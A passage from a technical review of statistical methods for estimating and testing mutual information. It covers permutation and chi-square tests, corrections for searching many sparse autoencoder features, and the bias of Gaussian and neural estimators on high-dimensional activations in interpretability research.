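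Many researchers use b/B instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake throughout the genetics literature. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, b/B leads to a rejection when b is 0 or 1, so the false alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles, it is 5.1%, which is harmless for a single test. But b/B can also be exactly zero, which causes serious problems in large searches.

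Shuffling has another advantage over the bootstrap. It never duplicates a data point, so it works with nearest-neighbour estimators, which the bootstrap badly distorts.

### What the researcher may shuffle

The rank argument requires the shuffled units to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely if the two variables are independent. Prompts drawn independently from the same source meet this condition.

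The condition fails if the 400 prompts are really 100 prompts in four wordings each. Shuffling the 400 rows separately would still give a p-value of 0.028. The researcher should instead shuffle property values among the 100 prompts and give all four wordings of a prompt the same new value. The p-value is then about 0.36.

Consecutive tokens are not exchangeable either, because features and topics persist. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to cut one series into blocks, shuffle the blocks and leave the other series unchanged. This keeps the order within each block and breaks it only where blocks meet. The blocks must be longer than the stretch over which values stay related, and there must be enough of them to give many different orderings.

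Another option is to shift one whole series in time relative to the other, moving values that run off the end back to the start. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022) used this method in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* to find place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. When they shuffled individual time points instead, more neurons passed the test. Some of the extra ones were probably false positives, because neighbouring time points are related.

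Shuffling causes a less obvious problem with regression residuals. Suppose a researcher predicts an activation from prompt length and then tests whether the prediction error still depends on length. The regression has removed all linear correlation between length and the errors, but shuffling the errors brings some back by chance. The shuffled data therefore differ from the original even if no dependence remains. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (Berrett and Samworth, 2017) avoids this by simulating new errors from an assumed distribution and passing them through the same regression.

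### The chi-square test

For a table of counts, the researcher can get a p-value without shuffling by comparing 2NÎ with the limiting chi-square distribution derived earlier. In the running example, 2NÎ is 5.36 with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.021. The 5% threshold is 3.84, so with 400 prompts any estimate above 0.0048 nats is significant at that level.

The permutation test's p-value, 0.028, is larger than the chi-square test's because of ties. About 1.3% of shuffles produce the same estimate as the original data, and the permutation test counts all of them, while the smooth chi-square curve in effect counts about half. Both tests reject independence at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

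One could also use Pearson's χ², which is 5.33 here. *Semiparametric estimation of mutual information and related criteria* compares tests based on a family of dependence measures that includes both statistics. It finds that the test based on mutual information is the most efficient, meaning that its p-value shrinks fastest as N grows when the variables are dependent. When the dependence is weak, the two statistics are nearly equal, so the choice hardly matters.

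In sparse tables, the choice of statistic matters for the chi-square test. In the earlier example of two independent variables with 20 bins each and 400 observations, the chi-square distribution with 361 degrees of freedom has a mean of 361. Pearson's χ² averages about 362, but 2NÎ averages about 420, so a test based on 2NÎ would wrongly reject independence in roughly 70% of samples. A permutation test would be valid with either statistic, because the shuffled tables are equally sparse and have the same bias as the original.

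A valid permutation test may still fail to detect dependence. If the researcher puts 400 pairs of unbinned continuous values into the plug-in formula, the estimate is ln 400 for the original data and for every shuffle, so the p-value is 1 however strong the dependence is.

### Berrett and Samworth's nearest-neighbour test

Continuous variables need a statistic that avoids this problem. Berrett and Samworth's permutation test, MINT, uses entropy estimates based on nearest-neighbour distances. Large distances indicate a spread-out distribution and so a high entropy. The test averages over several neighbours, using weights that cancel much of the bias.

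Shuffling does not change the values of X or Y, so their separate entropies are the same for every shuffle and cancel from the comparison. MINT therefore estimates only the joint entropy, and bases the p-value on the number of shuffles whose estimate is as low as the original's. Berrett and Samworth prove that the false alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level, whatever the sample size, number of neighbours or number of shuffles.

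They also prove two results about power, the probability of detecting a dependence that exists. If the researcher knows the distribution of one variable and can simulate new values of it, the power approaches 100% for every sufficiently smooth distribution whose mutual information exceeds a threshold, which can shrink faster than 1/√N. If neither distribution is known, the power still approaches 100%, but the proof covers only mutual information above some fixed level, which can be as small as one likes but can't shrink as N grows. Neither result gives the N needed for a particular data set.

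The choice of k, the number of neighbours, could bias the test. A researcher who tried 20 values of k and reported the smallest p-value would get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. One version of MINT averages the entropy estimates over k from 1 to 20, both for the original data and for each shuffle, which keeps the false alarm rate correct. Any other choice that depends on the data, such as the number of bins, is also safe if the researcher repeats the whole procedure on every shuffle.

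### How many observations detection takes

For a 2 by 2 table, the approximation used for the bootstrap, 2NÎ ≈ (Z + √λ)², also gives the power of the test. The only change is that λ is now 2NI, where I is the true mutual information. The test rejects independence at the 5% level when Z + √λ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The lower case is negligible here, so the power is the probability that Z exceeds 1.96 − √λ. A standard normal variable exceeds −0.84 with a probability of 80%. For 80% power, √λ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, which makes λ about 7.85. Hence

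N ≈ 7.85 / (2I) ≈ 4 / I

Detecting 0.01 nats takes about 400 independent observations, and detecting 0.001 nats takes about 4,000. Measuring the same values to within 10% takes 50 times as many.

If the true mutual information in the running example is 0.0067 nats, 80% power requires nearly 600 prompts. With 400 prompts, the power is 64%, so more than a third of repeat studies would give no significant result. If the true value were 0.003 nats, the power would be about 34%. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of independence unless N is well above 4/I, where I is the smallest mutual information that would matter.

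Larger tables need more data because the test covers more kinds of dependence. If the researcher sorts the activation into 20 levels, the test has 19 degrees of freedom and needs about 10/I observations. The finer levels are worthwhile only if they capture at least two and a half times as much mutual information.

### Significance and size

The p-value depends on both the strength of the dependence and the sample size. With 40,000 prompts in the same proportions as the running example, the dependence would be no stronger and the estimate would still be 0.0067 nats, but 2NÎ would be 536 and the p-value about 10⁻¹¹⁸.

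With 400,000 prompts, the researcher could detect mutual information of 0.00001 nats. A dependence that weak might mean that the property is present in 50.4% of prompts where the feature fires and 49.9% of the others. A slight difference in length or topic between the two groups could easily produce that gap. Researchers often collect activations from millions of tokens, so almost any feature and property may show a statistically significant dependence.

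In Sheintuch and colleagues' recordings, the share of neurons that passed the test for place cells increased with the length of the recording, although the neurons were the same. A count of significant neurons or features thus partly depends on how much data the researcher collected.

To show that a dependence is large enough to matter, the researcher can choose a threshold in advance and test whether the mutual information exceeds it, as Zaffalon and Hutter did with 0.003 nats. The dependence in the running example is statistically significant, but the data do not show that it exceeds even this low threshold, which lies well inside the bootstrap interval.

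Some researchers instead report how many standard deviations the estimate lies above the mean of the shuffles. In the running example this z-score is about 3.1. The null distribution is strongly skewed, so the real p-value is more than 20 times larger than the 0.001 that a normal distribution would give. Sheintuch and colleagues say that such scores also increase with sample size, which makes them a poor measure of the strength of a dependence.

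### Subtracting the permutation null

The mean of the shuffled estimates can also be used to estimate the bias. In the running example, subtracting 0.00125 from 0.0067 leaves about 0.0055 nats, the same result as the Miller-Madow correction gives.

Berman, Kao and colleagues (2026) use this correction in *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* to compare how dependence fades with distance between the states of atoms in a simulated grid and between symbols in a text. The dependence between distant atoms or symbols is close to zero, so even a small bias could look like a long-range effect. At each distance, they subtract the mean estimate from shuffled data and keep any negative results to avoid reintroducing an upward bias.

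The correction is exact only if the variables are independent, because shuffled data have the bias of independent data. It is nearly exact for dependent variables if every cell of the table is possible and contains many samples. Otherwise it can subtract too much, because shuffling fills cells that the real data leave empty. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias in simulated recordings of neurons fell as the true information rose, because fewer responses were then possible.

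Subtracting the shuffled average can introduce a large error. Suppose X and Y each take 20 equally likely values and X determines Y, so the true mutual information is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. With 400 observations, the plug-in estimate averages 2.97 nats. Shuffling spreads the data over 400 cells, and the shuffled estimates average about 0.53 nats. Subtracting that average leaves about 2.45 nats, which is 18% too low.

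Sheintuch and colleagues tested the correction on simulated place cells, using a measure of information per spike that is closely related to mutual information. With 20 minutes of data, subtracting the shuffles gave 86% of the true value on average. They propose subtracting a scaled amount instead. If S is the mean of the shuffled estimates and n is the size of a smaller subsample, then

Î_corrected = Î(N) − S(N) × [Î(n) − Î(N)] / [S(n) − S(N)]

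The fraction compares how fast the real and shuffled estimates fall as the sample grows, which indicates how large the real bias is relative to the shuffled bias. This version reached 90% of the true value with less than 6 minutes of data. In the running example, with n = 40, the fraction is about 1, so the two corrections agree.

Simple subtraction is therefore adequate for a small estimate from a well-filled table. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports the same pattern, with a slight underestimate when the true information is high and less bias when it is low. The test is still needed after subtraction, because about a third of corrected estimates from independent 2 by 2 tables are positive.

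### Searching through thousands of features

All of these p-values assume that the researcher chose the feature before looking at the data, but researchers often search a whole sparse autoencoder for the features most related to some property.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) describes a search of this kind. The aim is to make a language model ask a particular type of question, such as one about causes or evidence, by adding a vector to its activations. Morise collected 10,000 to 16,000 sample questions of each type and recorded how often each of 65,536 features fired on them. A feature's score is the mutual information between whether it fires and which of two data sets the text comes from. An algorithm then builds the vector from the features that should bring the total score closest to the target.

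With 10,000 independent samples in each of two data sets, a feature unrelated to the label would have an average score of 0.000025 nats. The largest of 65,536 such scores would be about 0.0005 nats, so a feature that scores well above this is probably related to the label. If every feature fires at least occasionally, the false scores add up to about 1.6 nats, even for two data sets with identical distributions. This probably has little effect on which features the algorithm selects, but it matters to anyone who uses the total to measure how different two data sets are. Morise judged the method by the questions the model then produced on 200 separate samples, which is a stronger test than the scores themselves.

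Searches with less data are much riskier. Suppose the researcher in the running example tests 10,000 features on the same 400 prompts, and none of them has anything to do with the property. About 200 of the estimates, or 2%, would exceed the original estimate of 0.0067 nats by chance. The largest would be about 0.019 nats, nearly three times the original estimate and 15 times the average false dependence. Its p-value would be about 0.0001, which would seem convincing to someone who didn't know about the other tests.

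### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, a p-value must be at most 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.000005, to count as significant. The chance of one or more false alarms among all the features is then at most 5%, however the features are related. With 400 prompts, this requires an estimate above about 0.026 nats, and the estimate of 0.0067 is far below that.

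The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their share among the features it selects, known as the false discovery rate. With m tests and a target rate q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Select the features with the k smallest p-values.

If the tests are independent or positively related, the expected share of false discoveries is at most q. The feature in the running example, with a p-value of 0.021, would qualify at q = 0.05 only if more than 4,000 of the 10,000 features had p-values at least as small.

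The two methods can give different results. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features each have a true mutual information of 0.03 nats with the property and the rest have none. With 400 prompts, Bonferroni would find about 63 of the 100 and rarely select a false one. Benjamini-Hochberg would find about 92, along with about five false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg list is better for choosing candidates to study further, but a claim about one feature needs the stricter Bonferroni standard.

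With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests, a 2 by 2 table needs about 15/I observations for 80% power, less than four times as many as it would need for a single test.

A stricter threshold requires many more shuffles. The smallest possible permutation p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a threshold of 0.000005 requires at least 199,999 shuffles for each feature. Using b/B instead allows p-values of zero, but Phipson and Smyth show that this produces false positives. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and they would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

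A method that takes less computation is to shuffle the property values, re-estimate the mutual information for every feature with that same shuffle, and record only the largest estimate. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives the distribution of the maximum under independence, and the researcher compares each original estimate with it. For 10,000 unrelated features, the 5% threshold is again about 0.026 nats. If many of the features fire on the same prompts, they amount to fewer separate tests and the threshold is lower, whereas the Bonferroni correction does not adjust for this overlap.

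*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The knockoffs are correlated with each other and with the other features just as the originals are, but they add no information about the label beyond what the originals provide. A classifier uses both sets to predict the label, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For a feature that adds nothing, the score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false.

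Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 film-review sentences and the 512 most active features of an autoencoder, with positive or negative sentiment as the label. It selected 129 features at a target rate of 10%. The knockoffs assume Gaussian features, but autoencoder features are zero most of the time, which makes the result less certain. The test can also miss real dependence, so it does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. In addition, it tests whether a feature helps to predict the label given all the others, so two features that carry the same information could both fail even if each has high mutual information with the label.

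### Why the best feature looks too good

These corrections reduce false alarms, but they do not make the selected estimates accurate. A feature ranks at the top partly because of its true dependence and partly because random error raised its estimate, so the largest estimate is usually too high.

Estimates that pass a significance threshold are inflated most when power is low. Suppose a feature's true mutual information is 0.0067 nats and a researcher tests 10,000 features with 400 prompts. The feature's estimate passes the Bonferroni threshold in only about 1% of samples, and when it does, it is at least 0.026 nats, nearly four times the true value. If only estimates that pass are published, every published estimate of this feature would be inflated by at least that much.

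The bootstrap doesn't reveal that an estimate is high by chance, because it resamples the same prompts that made it high. For the best of 10,000 unrelated features, with an estimate of 0.019 nats, the 95% percentile interval would run from about 0.005 to 0.043 nats. Even the lower end is almost four times the average estimate for an unrelated feature, although the true mutual information is zero.

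The remedy is to re-estimate the dependence on data that played no part in the selection, so that the usual tests and intervals apply again. On 400 new prompts, the unrelated feature that scored highest in the original data would have an average estimate of 0.00125 nats, like any other unrelated feature. If the researcher re-tests only ten selected features, the Bonferroni correction is for ten tests instead of 10,000.

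If no new prompts are available, the researcher can split the existing ones before the search. With only 200 prompts in each half, however, the largest false estimate in the search rises to about 0.038 nats, and the second half has 80% power only for dependence above 0.02 nats. Different wordings of a prompt, or tokens from one document, must stay in the same half, or the lucky errors will carry over. The researcher can use the second half only once, because trying another feature after the first one fails there makes that half part of the search.

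Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, split their data this way. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each task, and another 1,755 to measure the effects of changing those features. The split prevents the selection from inflating the measured effects, but it doesn't show that an association is causal. When they switched off single features, predictions based on associations had the right direction in only 17% to 35% of the cases where the model's output changed. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation, were right in 91% to 97%. The association-based figures are probably below 50% because those predictions used only the last token of each prompt, and so predicted no change for features that are never active on that token.

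## Why do high-dimensional variables need so many more samples?

A 2 by 2 table can record how often a feature is active or inactive when a property is present or absent. But interpretability researchers also want to estimate the mutual information between whole layers of a network, and a layer's activation at one token is a vector of many numbers, 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model. Each extra dimension adds ways for independent variables to look dependent by chance. The number of extra samples needed depends largely on what the researcher can assume about the data.

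### The exact bias for Gaussian variables

If X and Y are Gaussian vectors, the researcher only has to estimate covariances. Suppose X has p components and Y has r. Their mutual information is

I = ½ ln [ det(C_X) det(C_Y) / det(C) ]

where C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of X and Y, and C is the covariance matrix of all p + r components together. The determinant, det, measures the volume over which the data spread. The plug-in estimate uses sample covariance matrices instead.

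The logarithm of a sample determinant is too low on average. To see why, take k independent standard normal variables and treat the N observed values of each as an arrow in N-dimensional space. The determinant of their sample covariance matrix, multiplied by N^k, is the squared volume of the slanted box that the k arrows span. This squared volume is the product of the squared length of the first arrow, the squared distance of the second from the line along the first, the squared distance of the third from the plane of the first two, and so on. The i-th factor follows a chi-square distribution with N − i + 1 degrees of freedom, because the earlier arrows already span i − 1 of the N dimensions.

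The average logarithm of a chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom is ψ(m/2) + ln 2, where ψ is the digamma function from the KSG formula. For a sample covariance matrix S of k variables, therefore,

average ln det(S) = ln det(C) + Σ [ ψ((N − i + 1)/2) − ln(N/2) ]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to k. The true covariances appear only in ln det(C), so the error is the same whether or not the variables are correlated. Applying this to all three determinants, with k equal to p, r and p + r, cancels most of the terms and leaves

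bias = ½ Σ [ ψ((N − i + 1)/2) − ψ((N − r − i + 1)/2) ]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to p. If the researcher also estimates the means from the data, N − 1 replaces N.

Every term is positive because ψ is an increasing function, and a larger r makes every term larger. Adding useless variables therefore always raises the average estimate, as Rice shows with a simulation. Five variables had a true mutual information of 0.436 nats with five others, with N = 250. After Rice added 80 variables of pure noise to one side, the average estimate rose from 0.485 to 1.494 nats. Subtracting the exact bias kept it between 0.433 and 0.440 nats throughout. A standard method for cleaning noisy covariance matrices removed the real dependence along with the false dependence, and its estimate ended at 0.004 nats.

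When p and r are small compared with N, the bias is close to pr/(2N), the simple count used earlier. If p and r instead grow in proportion to N, with p = aN and r = bN, Rice shows that the bias approaches

(N/2) [ (1 − a − b) ln(1 − a − b) − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) − (1 − b) ln(1 − b) ]

The bias then grows along with the sample, while the standard deviation of the estimate for independent variables levels off.

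| N | Dimensions of X and Y | Simple count pr/(2N) (nats) | Actual bias (nats) | Standard deviation if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 and 10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 100 and 100 | 20.0 | 36.5 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 25 and 50 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 768 and 768 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 0.06 |

The last row could describe two layers of a small language model. Even if their activations were independent, 10,000 tokens would give an estimate of about 32 nats. With 1,024 dimensions per layer, the estimate would be about 59 nats, so a comparison between models of different widths might mostly reflect the difference in width. Reducing the bias to 0.1 nats for 768 dimensions would take about three million independent observations. With fewer than 1,536 observations, the sample covariance matrix of all the components has a determinant of zero, so the formula gives no finite answer.

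Subtracting the bias solves much of this problem when the data are Gaussian, but it doesn't show which directions are dependent. In the 768-dimensional example, the most correlated pair of linear combinations, one from each layer, would have a sample correlation of about 0.53 even if the layers were independent. By Rice's threshold, a real dependence along a single direction can be distinguished from this noise only if its correlation exceeds about 0.29, which corresponds to 0.043 nats of mutual information.

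The correction can also work on data that are only roughly Gaussian. Rice applied it to daily stock returns from eight carbon-intensive and four financial industries, in 250-day windows. Shifting one group's returns in time removed the real dependence, and the estimates then averaged 0.0653 nats, compared with a predicted bias of 0.0660. Rice cautions that this agreement may not hold with heavier tails or more dimensions.

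For strongly nonlinear data, however, the Gaussian formula's estimates can keep rising with the number of canonical correlations included, even when data are practically unlimited. Abdelaleem and colleagues found this after passing ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables through random neural networks to make two 500-dimensional vectors.

### The sample size without a Gaussian assumption

The bias of the Gaussian estimate grows with the product of the dimensions because a p-dimensional vector and an r-dimensional vector have pr correlations between them. Two 768-dimensional activations have about 590,000. Without a Gaussian model, the researcher has to learn the shape of the joint density, and the required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension.

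Abdelaleem and colleagues suppose that each component varies over a range A and that the smallest feature of the joint density has size a. Seeing every feature then requires samples in every box of side a, and there are (A/a)ᵖ⁺ʳ boxes. With only four boxes along each axis, two five-dimensional variables have about a million boxes, two ten-dimensional variables have about a trillion, and two 768-dimensional activations have about 10⁹²⁵. Nearly all the boxes are empty, as in a discrete table that has more cells than observations.

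In practice, traditional methods often fail when X and Y together have more than about ten dimensions. However, the argument assumes that the density could have a different shape in every box, and real data are usually more regular. Researchers who work with high-dimensional data have to assume some regularity, whether or not they state it.

One option is to restrict the form of the dependence between X and Y. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) first train a network for each variable to transform its distribution into a standard one. They then describe the remaining dependence with a mixture of simple Gaussian-based models, using held-out data to choose the number of components. This is a compromise between a single Gaussian, which may be too simple, and an unrestricted network, which may need too much data. But they still have to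 learn the full distribution of X and of Y, which becomes harder as the dimensions grow.

### Errors in both directions

The Gaussian plug-in estimate is too high in high dimensions, but other estimators can be far too low. Foresti and colleagues tested this with 100,000 training samples and a true mutual information of 2 nats per dimension. The table gives average estimates in nats for some of their data. MINDE uses diffusion models, which learn a distribution by training to remove noise from samples. One version of MINDE learns conditional distributions and the other learns joint distributions. The log-gamma data have heavy tails.

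| Estimator | Gaussian, 1 dimension (true value 2) | Gaussian, 8 dimensions (16) | Gaussian, 64 dimensions (128) | Log-gamma, 64 dimensions (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 2.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Weighted nearest-neighbour | 2.0 | 17.8 | 60.7 | 138.1 |
| InfoNCE | 1.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Belghazi and colleagues' neural estimator | 2.0 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| MINDE, conditional | 2.0 | 15.7 | 99.6 | 71.7 |
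| MINDE, joint | 2.0 | 15.7 | 103.1 | 287.5 |

The KSG estimate for Gaussian data fell from 8.9 to 5.0 nats while the true value rose from 16 to 128. KSG treats the density as constant within each neighbourhood, but this approximation fails in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbours are far away. If 100,000 points were spread evenly in 128 dimensions, a box containing one point on average would span 91% of the range along every axis. Averaging over neighbourhoods of this size hides most of the dependence.

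InfoNCE stayed at 6.24 nats, its ceiling for the batch size used. The joint version of MINDE was too low for the Gaussian data in 64 dimensions and more than twice the true value for the log-gamma data. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' 500-dimensional test, where the true value was 4 bits, it gave 412 bits from 16,384 samples and the conditional version gave 131. A researcher therefore can't assume that an estimate is a lower limit on the true value, or correct it by a standard amount.

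The number of dimensions alone does not determine which estimator will fail. Foresti and colleagues also tested 16-dimensional summaries of images, arranged in pairs that shared only the type of object shown. KSG was accurate to within 0.01 nats at every level of dependence. The weighted nearest-neighbour estimator's error equalled the true value each time, so it apparently returned zero.

### The ln N limit and the variance of neural estimators

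A very large mutual information is hard to establish for another reason, which applies in any number of dimensions. According to Foresti and colleagues, David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in 2020 that if a method gives a high-confidence lower bound for every possible distribution, that bound cannot exceed order ln N, where N is the number of samples.

An example shows why such a limit must exist. Suppose X is an arbitrary label drawn evenly from M possibilities, and Y is a copy of X. Their mutual information is ln M. If M is much larger than N, the sample will almost certainly contain no repeated labels. But if M is only N², the sample will still contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and it will then look the same as a sample from a much larger M. A method that returned more than ln(N²), or 2 ln N, for such samples would be wrong at least that often when M = N², so it could not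 claim 95% confidence for every distribution.

With 10,000 samples, 2 ln N is about 18 nats. This limit doesn't matter for an estimate of 0.0067 nats, but it does for a claim that two layers share 30 nats. It applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. If the data are Gaussian, the Gaussian formula can correctly return a larger value. In the Gaussian test above, MINDE's estimate was within about 25% of the true 128 nats, although ln N was only 11.5.

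Neural estimators that avoid the ceiling of InfoNCE tend to have high variance. The estimator of Belghazi and colleagues depends on an average of exp(T) over mismatched pairs, where T is the network's score for a pair. For the best possible network, exp(T) is proportional to the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities. When the dependence is strong, this ratio is close to zero for nearly all mismatched pairs and very large for a few. The ratio averages 1 over mismatched pairs, but its variance is at least e^I − 1, where I is the true mutual information in nats. The average over M independent mismatched pairs therefore has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/M, so M has to grow exponentially with I. At 10 nats, 22,000 pairs would leave a standard error at least as large as the average.

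A variant called SMILE limits the scores so that a few extreme pairs cannot dominate the estimate, which reduces variance but adds bias. When Abdelaleem and colleagues tested SMILE on data with a true mutual information of 8 bits, its estimate rose far above that value as the sample grew. They fixed this by making the network's internal summaries slightly random and penalizing overly precise ones, which stopped the network from fitting individual samples too closely.

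### When the dependence lies in a few dimensions

Two vectors can have thousands of components and still depend on each other in only a few directions. The researcher then needs enough samples to find those directions and measure the dependence along them, but not enough to cover the whole space.

Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, built a method on this idea. Two networks compress X and Y into codes of eight numbers each, and four more are trained to reconstruct both X and Y from each code. Reconstructing Y from the code for X is crucial because if X and Y each had thousands of independent components and only one component of X depended on Y, compressing them separately would probably discard that component. Gowri and colleagues train the networks on half of the data and apply KSG to the codes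 for the other half, so that dependence the networks fitted by chance does not enter the estimate.

The first test of the new method used Gaussian vectors with up to 5,000 components, of which between one and nine were dependent. With 2,000 samples and a true value between 0 and 2 bits, the method's estimates remained stable up to 5,000 dimensions. KSG, InfoNCE and the estimator of Belghazi and colleagues almost completely failed above 100 dimensions. In a second test, only one pair of components was dependent, with 1 bit of mutual information, and the target was an error below 0.1 bits. When each vector had 13 or more components, KSG could not reach this target with 10,000 samples. The new method never needed more than 4,000 samples in up to 50 dimensions. It lost this advantage when every component of X depended on a component of Y.

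It also did well on pairs of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image and 5,000 pairs. But Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it gave only 1.6 bits on their 500-dimensional data with 16,384 samples, when the true value was 4 bits. They attribute the error to an assumption that the data are linear and Gaussian, but this explanation seems incomplete because the compressing networks are nonlinear. Their data also had ten dependent dimensions, more than the default codes can hold, and KSG already underestimates strong dependence between eight-dimensional variables, as the table above shows.

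### Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol

Abdelaleem and colleagues instead learn the compression and estimate the mutual information in a single step. One network turns X into a short vector, another does the same for Y, and the score for a pair is the product of the two vectors, summed over their components. The full procedure is:

1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate approaches the logarithm of the batch size, use larger batches or an estimator without that ceiling.
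2. Keep some pairs out of training and compute the estimate on both sets as training proceeds. The training estimate keeps rising as the network overfits, while the held-out estimate rises and then falls. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, but report the training estimate from that point, because the held-out one is usually too low.
3. Split the data into 2 to 10 non-overlapping subsets and repeat the estimate on each.
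4. Increase the length of the short vectors until the estimates stop rising.
5. Plot the average estimate against the number of subsets. If the trend is close to a straight line, extend it to zero subsets, which corresponds to an infinite sample, and report that value with an error bar. If the trend stays curved after the smallest subsets are left out, report that the estimate is unreliable.

The main test used the 500-dimensional data, which had ten underlying dimensions and a true mutual information of 4 bits. With only 256 samples, the procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. It may have used slightly more data than that, because its stopping rule also uses a separate batch of 128 pairs. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits on the same kind of data, and extrapolating its estimates to an infinite sample did not help.

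With 16,384 samples, the procedure gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits. This estimate was worse than the one from the smaller sample, and its error bar excluded the true value, so the error bars are not reliable confidence intervals. Abdelaleem and colleagues consider modest underestimates a minor concern because they expect them to vanish as the sample grows, but here the underestimate appeared only in the larger sample.

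They also tried pairs of distorted digit images that shared only the digit's identity, so the true mutual information was 3.3 bits. The estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits with 16,384 pairs, and reliable results needed several thousand. For more complex colour photographs, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 pairs, but they levelled off quickly when the researchers started with a network already trained to recognize objects. Foresti and colleagues likewise found that neural estimators worked far better on images that another network had compressed first.

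### When the protocol fails

The first requirement is that the dependence lies in a few dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues repeated their test with the same 4 bits spread over 100 underlying dimensions, and the procedure found only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 dimensions, the estimates were far too low.

If two Gaussian variables share I nats of mutual information, spread evenly over K pairs of underlying dimensions, each pair has a squared correlation of roughly 2I/K. With N samples, chance correlations among K dimensions have a size of about √(K/N). The real correlations stand out only if they are larger than this, so the number of samples needed to detect the dependence grows in proportion to K²/I. Going from 10 to 100 underlying dimensions with the same total information therefore requires about 100 times as many samples. Measuring the dependence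 accurately takes more samples than detecting it.

By the same rule, the result with 256 samples does not carry over to weak dependence. The true value in that test was 4 bits, or 2.8 nats, about 400 times the 0.0067 nats in the running example. Detecting a dependence as weak as the one in the running example between vectors of the same kind would take at least 400 times as many samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues also ran the procedure on 40 standard data sets with up to 50 dimensions, but the smallest true value was 0.18 nats. They give no results for independent vectors, where an estimate taken from the training data could easily be too high. A permutation test would check for this if the researcher retrained the networks on every shuffle.

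Wrong estimates can also pass the checks. Abdelaleem and colleagues applied their procedure to another neural estimator, GAN-DIME, on the 500-dimensional data, where the true value was 4 bits. With 256 samples, the estimate was 1.14 ± 0.15 bits, although the trend satisfied their rule for a straight line. The fitted line lay above the points for the smallest subsets, so they added a check for this pattern. With 16,384 samples, the trend was nearly straight and the estimate was 3.51 ± 0.06 bits. They write that their procedure detects this underestimate, but a researcher who did not know the true value would have had little reason to doubt the estimate.

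The estimate also depends on the size of the network. One standard data set twists five-dimensional Gaussian variables into spirals and has a true mutual information of 1.02 nats. A small network gave 0.64 ± 0.04 nats and passed the straight-line check, while a larger one gave 1.04 ± 0.08 nats and failed it. The small network's trend looked stable because it missed more than a third of the dependence at every sample size, and only the comparison with a larger network revealed the error.

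## How well supported are dependence findings in neural network interpretability?

Researchers in four interpretability studies handle these problems differently. Piras and colleagues estimate mutual information between pairs of single variables and attach error bars. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compress activations into discrete codes and compare the resulting estimates only with one another. Qian and colleagues use a different measure of dependence. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) audit a finding from their earlier work on a protein model after it failed to replicate.

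| Study | Variables | Data | Estimator | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piras and colleagues | One compressed variable and a label, a physical quantity or another compressed variable | Synthetic images, simulated dark matter haloes, stellar spectra | Gaussian mixture (GMM-MI) | Bootstrap standard deviation |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Two discrete codes, each for a block of activations | Synthetic grammar, path-finding, natural text | Plug-in | Analysis of the finite-sample error |
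| Qian and colleagues | The last-layer activation at one step and the activation for the correct answer | 100 maths problems | Kernel dependence score (HSIC) | None for individual scores |
| Rahimimovassagh and colleagues | One component of a layer's activations and one measured interaction between mutations | 7,352 sets of protein variants for training, 245 for validation, 613 for testing | Four neural estimators | Spread across seeds, runs and pairings |

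### Single variables with error bars

Piras and colleagues apply GMM-MI to variational autoencoders, in which one network compresses an image or a spectrum into a few numbers, called latents, and a second network rebuilds the original from them. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each input's latent distribution and a fixed prior. A larger β encourages the latents to describe separate properties. For dark matter haloes, the second network receives the latents and a radius and predicts the density at that radius. The researchers use mutual information to find out which physical quantity each latent describes and whether the latents are separate.

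Each estimate involves only two variables, so it avoids the problems of high dimensions. In tests with 200 samples, the method also agreed well with the true values for two skewed distributions. For the images, the second variable is a label, and the method fits a separate mixture to the latent for each label value. If the label has v equally common values, the true mutual information cannot exceed ln v.

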